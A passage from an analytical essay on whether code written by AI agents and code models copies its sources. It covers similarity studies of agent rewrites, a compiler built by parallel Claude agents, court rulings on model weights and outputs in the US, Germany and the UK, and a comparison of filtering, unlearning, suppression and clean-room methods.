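The researchers then ran the new-architecture prompt three times with each of three agents on all six projects. Of the 54 rewrites, 46 passed the tests, 42 had a similarity below 25%, and six were below 5%. Scores varied widely when the same agent repeated a rewrite. Claude's three rewrites of one project, a tool for setting up private networks, scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Every agent scored below 25% at least once on every project, so someone who wanted a low score could repeat the rewrite and publish the version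 with the lowest one.

A low score can be weak evidence of independence, so Moumoula and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it is evidence of neither copying nor independence. In their data, rewrites of unrelated projects scored at most 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites (41%) scored no higher than that against their own originals. If every independent program would also score at most 10.5%, a score in that range is about two and a half times as likely for independent code as for code that an agent wrote with access to the original. This evidence nearly disappears if the author can run the rewrite three times and choose the lowest score, because the chance of at least one score in that range rises to 79% if the runs are independent.

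Chardet's 1.29% is also below 1.8%, the lowest score of any finished rewrite in the study. This slightly favours Blanchard, but chardet wasn't among the six projects, and scores for different programs may not be comparable.

The study also looked for traces that survive rewriting, such as imported libraries, unusual strings and numerical settings. The 54 rewrites retained 48% of their originals' traces on average, while unrelated projects contained only 13% of them. This overlap doesn't prove origin, because independent programs for the same task also share many traces. Any face-swapping tool, for example, needs much the same libraries. One of the researchers wrote an independent program for each project from a description and the tests. On a slightly different set of traces, these programs contained 50% and the agents' rewrites 45%.

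The comparison follows the same reasoning as NEC's clean-room experiment, and Moumoula and colleagues compare it to the filtering in *Altai*. But they had only one independent program per project, all written by the same person, who extended the programs after seeing early results.

Only the session records, meaning the prompts, logs and workspace contents, showed that the agents had had access to the originals; neither kind of measurement revealed it. In the chardet rewrite, for example, Blanchard's published plan shows that Claude consulted the old file, which can't be inferred from the similarity score.

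### A compiler written without internet access

Anthropic has used the term "clean room" more loosely. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, written in early 2026 by its researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust that can build a working Linux kernel. Carlini calls the result "a clean-room implementation" and explains that Claude had no internet access at any point during development.

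That describes Claude's access during the project but not its training, which almost certainly included open-source compilers such as GCC. The project also had no separate team to write a specification. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, wrote on his company Modular's website that the project's design documents show detailed knowledge of earlier systems. He finds it "ridiculous" to criticize this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. In making this fair defence of the project, he also concedes that Claude had seen the earlier work.

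The programmer antirez thinks Carlini was right to withhold internet access and other compilers' source code. But antirez would have supplied the processor manuals and summaries of compiler research, because such general knowledge doesn't compromise a clean room. This matches the older practice, in which the second team has to be kept only from the original's expression.

The agents also ran GCC. When they had trouble with the Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had handled. The first team in a clean room also observes a program's behaviour in this way. The new compiler wasn't a complete replacement for GCC, because it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

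### Whether weights or outputs are copies

A clean room governs how people write a program, but a code model may raise a copyright problem before anyone uses it to write one. Courts in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom have ruled on parts of this issue with different results, partly because the claims differed.

Of the main cases, only *Doe v. GitHub* is about code. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence. They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing or altering such "copyright management information". A federal district court in California dismissed this claim in 2024 because the complaint didn't plausibly allege identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims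 for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote that the tools create new works that never contained the information, rather than removing it from an existing copy. The court refused to consider a second theory, about the input side, because the programmers had forfeited it. The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract.

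The court in *Doe v. GitHub* didn't decide whether training, weights or outputs infringe copyright, because the remaining claims didn't include ordinary copyright infringement. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) overstates the decision in its headline, which credits the court with saving AI training. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting the defendants, does acknowledge that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that similarity can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed copyright management information. If Copilot outputs a programmer's function without its GPL notice, the missing notice alone is not enough for a claim under section 1202(b), but a copyright or contract claim might still succeed.

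The Munich Regional Court ruled on model weights in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which a German music rights society sued over nine well-known songs whose lyrics GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reproduce almost word for word. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 the court found reproduction both in the model, through memorization, and in the output. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself. According to the law firm CMS, the court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs and held the company responsible. The case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

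The same regional court took a similar view in July 2026 in *GEMA v. Suno*, a case about a model that generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a compressed and slightly inexact form (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

In November 2025, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claims about outputs and about training, which had taken place outside the UK. The main copyright question left was whether Stable Diffusion, Stability's image-generating model, was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the country. The court held that it was not, because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal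 on this point.

The *Suno* ruling may not contradict *Getty* as directly as the Freelance says. The Munich court had evidence that the models reproduced specific works, while the London court proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion contained no copies. Both results fit Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, under which a model is a copy only of the works that someone can reconstruct from it. By that definition, a model that had memorized a GPL program would resemble the models in Munich, while one that had learned only general programming from it would resemble Stable Diffusion. None of these courts treated different text with equivalent behaviour as a copy.

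If the higher court upholds the ruling against OpenAI, developers who offer code models in Germany will have a reason to prefer filtering or effective unlearning to suppression, because suppression leaves the memorized copy in the weights.

### Four ways to keep code out

Clean rooms and the three methods for code models keep the original out at different points, and they leave different evidence behind.

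| Method | What it keeps out | Evidence that remains | Is equivalent output allowed? | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The file, from the training data | A dataset that others can search, if the developer publishes it | Yes | A copy gets in under another licence or by another route |
| Unlearning | The file's influence, from the weights | Test results, ideally alongside a reference model's | Yes, if the reference model could write it too | The code returns after further training, or programming ability falls |
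| Suppression | The code, from the output | The filter's settings and logs | Usually, although a strong intervention may block it | A rewritten copy gets through, or a user removes the filter |
| Clean room | The original code, from the second team | The specification, messages and access records | Yes, it is the goal | The specification carries over expression, or a team member has seen the code |

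A model trained on filtered data is like an engineer who never saw the code. An unlearned model is like one who saw it and has to forget it, and a suppressed model is like one who remembers it but has a colleague check everything she writes.

The comparison between clean-room engineering and filtering works fairly well for text, but an engineer usually knows whether she has worked on a rival's program, while a model developer has to search hundreds of millions of files and may miss a renamed copy. The clean-room engineer also receives a specification and has to get the prices in the fee function right. A filtered model given only the function's first line should have to invent the prices, so a correct price list would be a sign that the filter had missed something.

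The clean-room comparison is too pessimistic about unlearning in one respect, because forgetting is easier to test in a model than in a person. Clean-room managers exclude engineers who have seen the code because nobody can verify that they have forgotten it. Researchers can question a model thousands of times, retrain it and examine its hidden states. These tests could in principle provide better evidence of forgetting than an engineer's promise, but so far they have mostly shown that the knowledge is still there.

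The law also treats an engineer's memory of a program differently from a model's. The engineer's memory isn't a copy, so she infringes only if she reproduces the program's expression. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a model that has memorized the program is an infringing copy even if it never outputs the program.

An engineer who has never seen a program doesn't try to avoid resembling it. NEC's outside engineer wrote microcode much like Intel's because the task left him little choice. A model under UNBIND, by contrast, matched the forgotten code far less closely than a model that hadn't trained on it. Similarly, in four of the six projects Moumoula and colleagues studied, the independent program had more traces of the original than the average rewrite by a coding agent, possibly because the agents had instructions to restructure the code and moved away from its names and constants. Someone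 who knows the original can deliberately avoid it, so unusually low similarity may be a sign of exposure.
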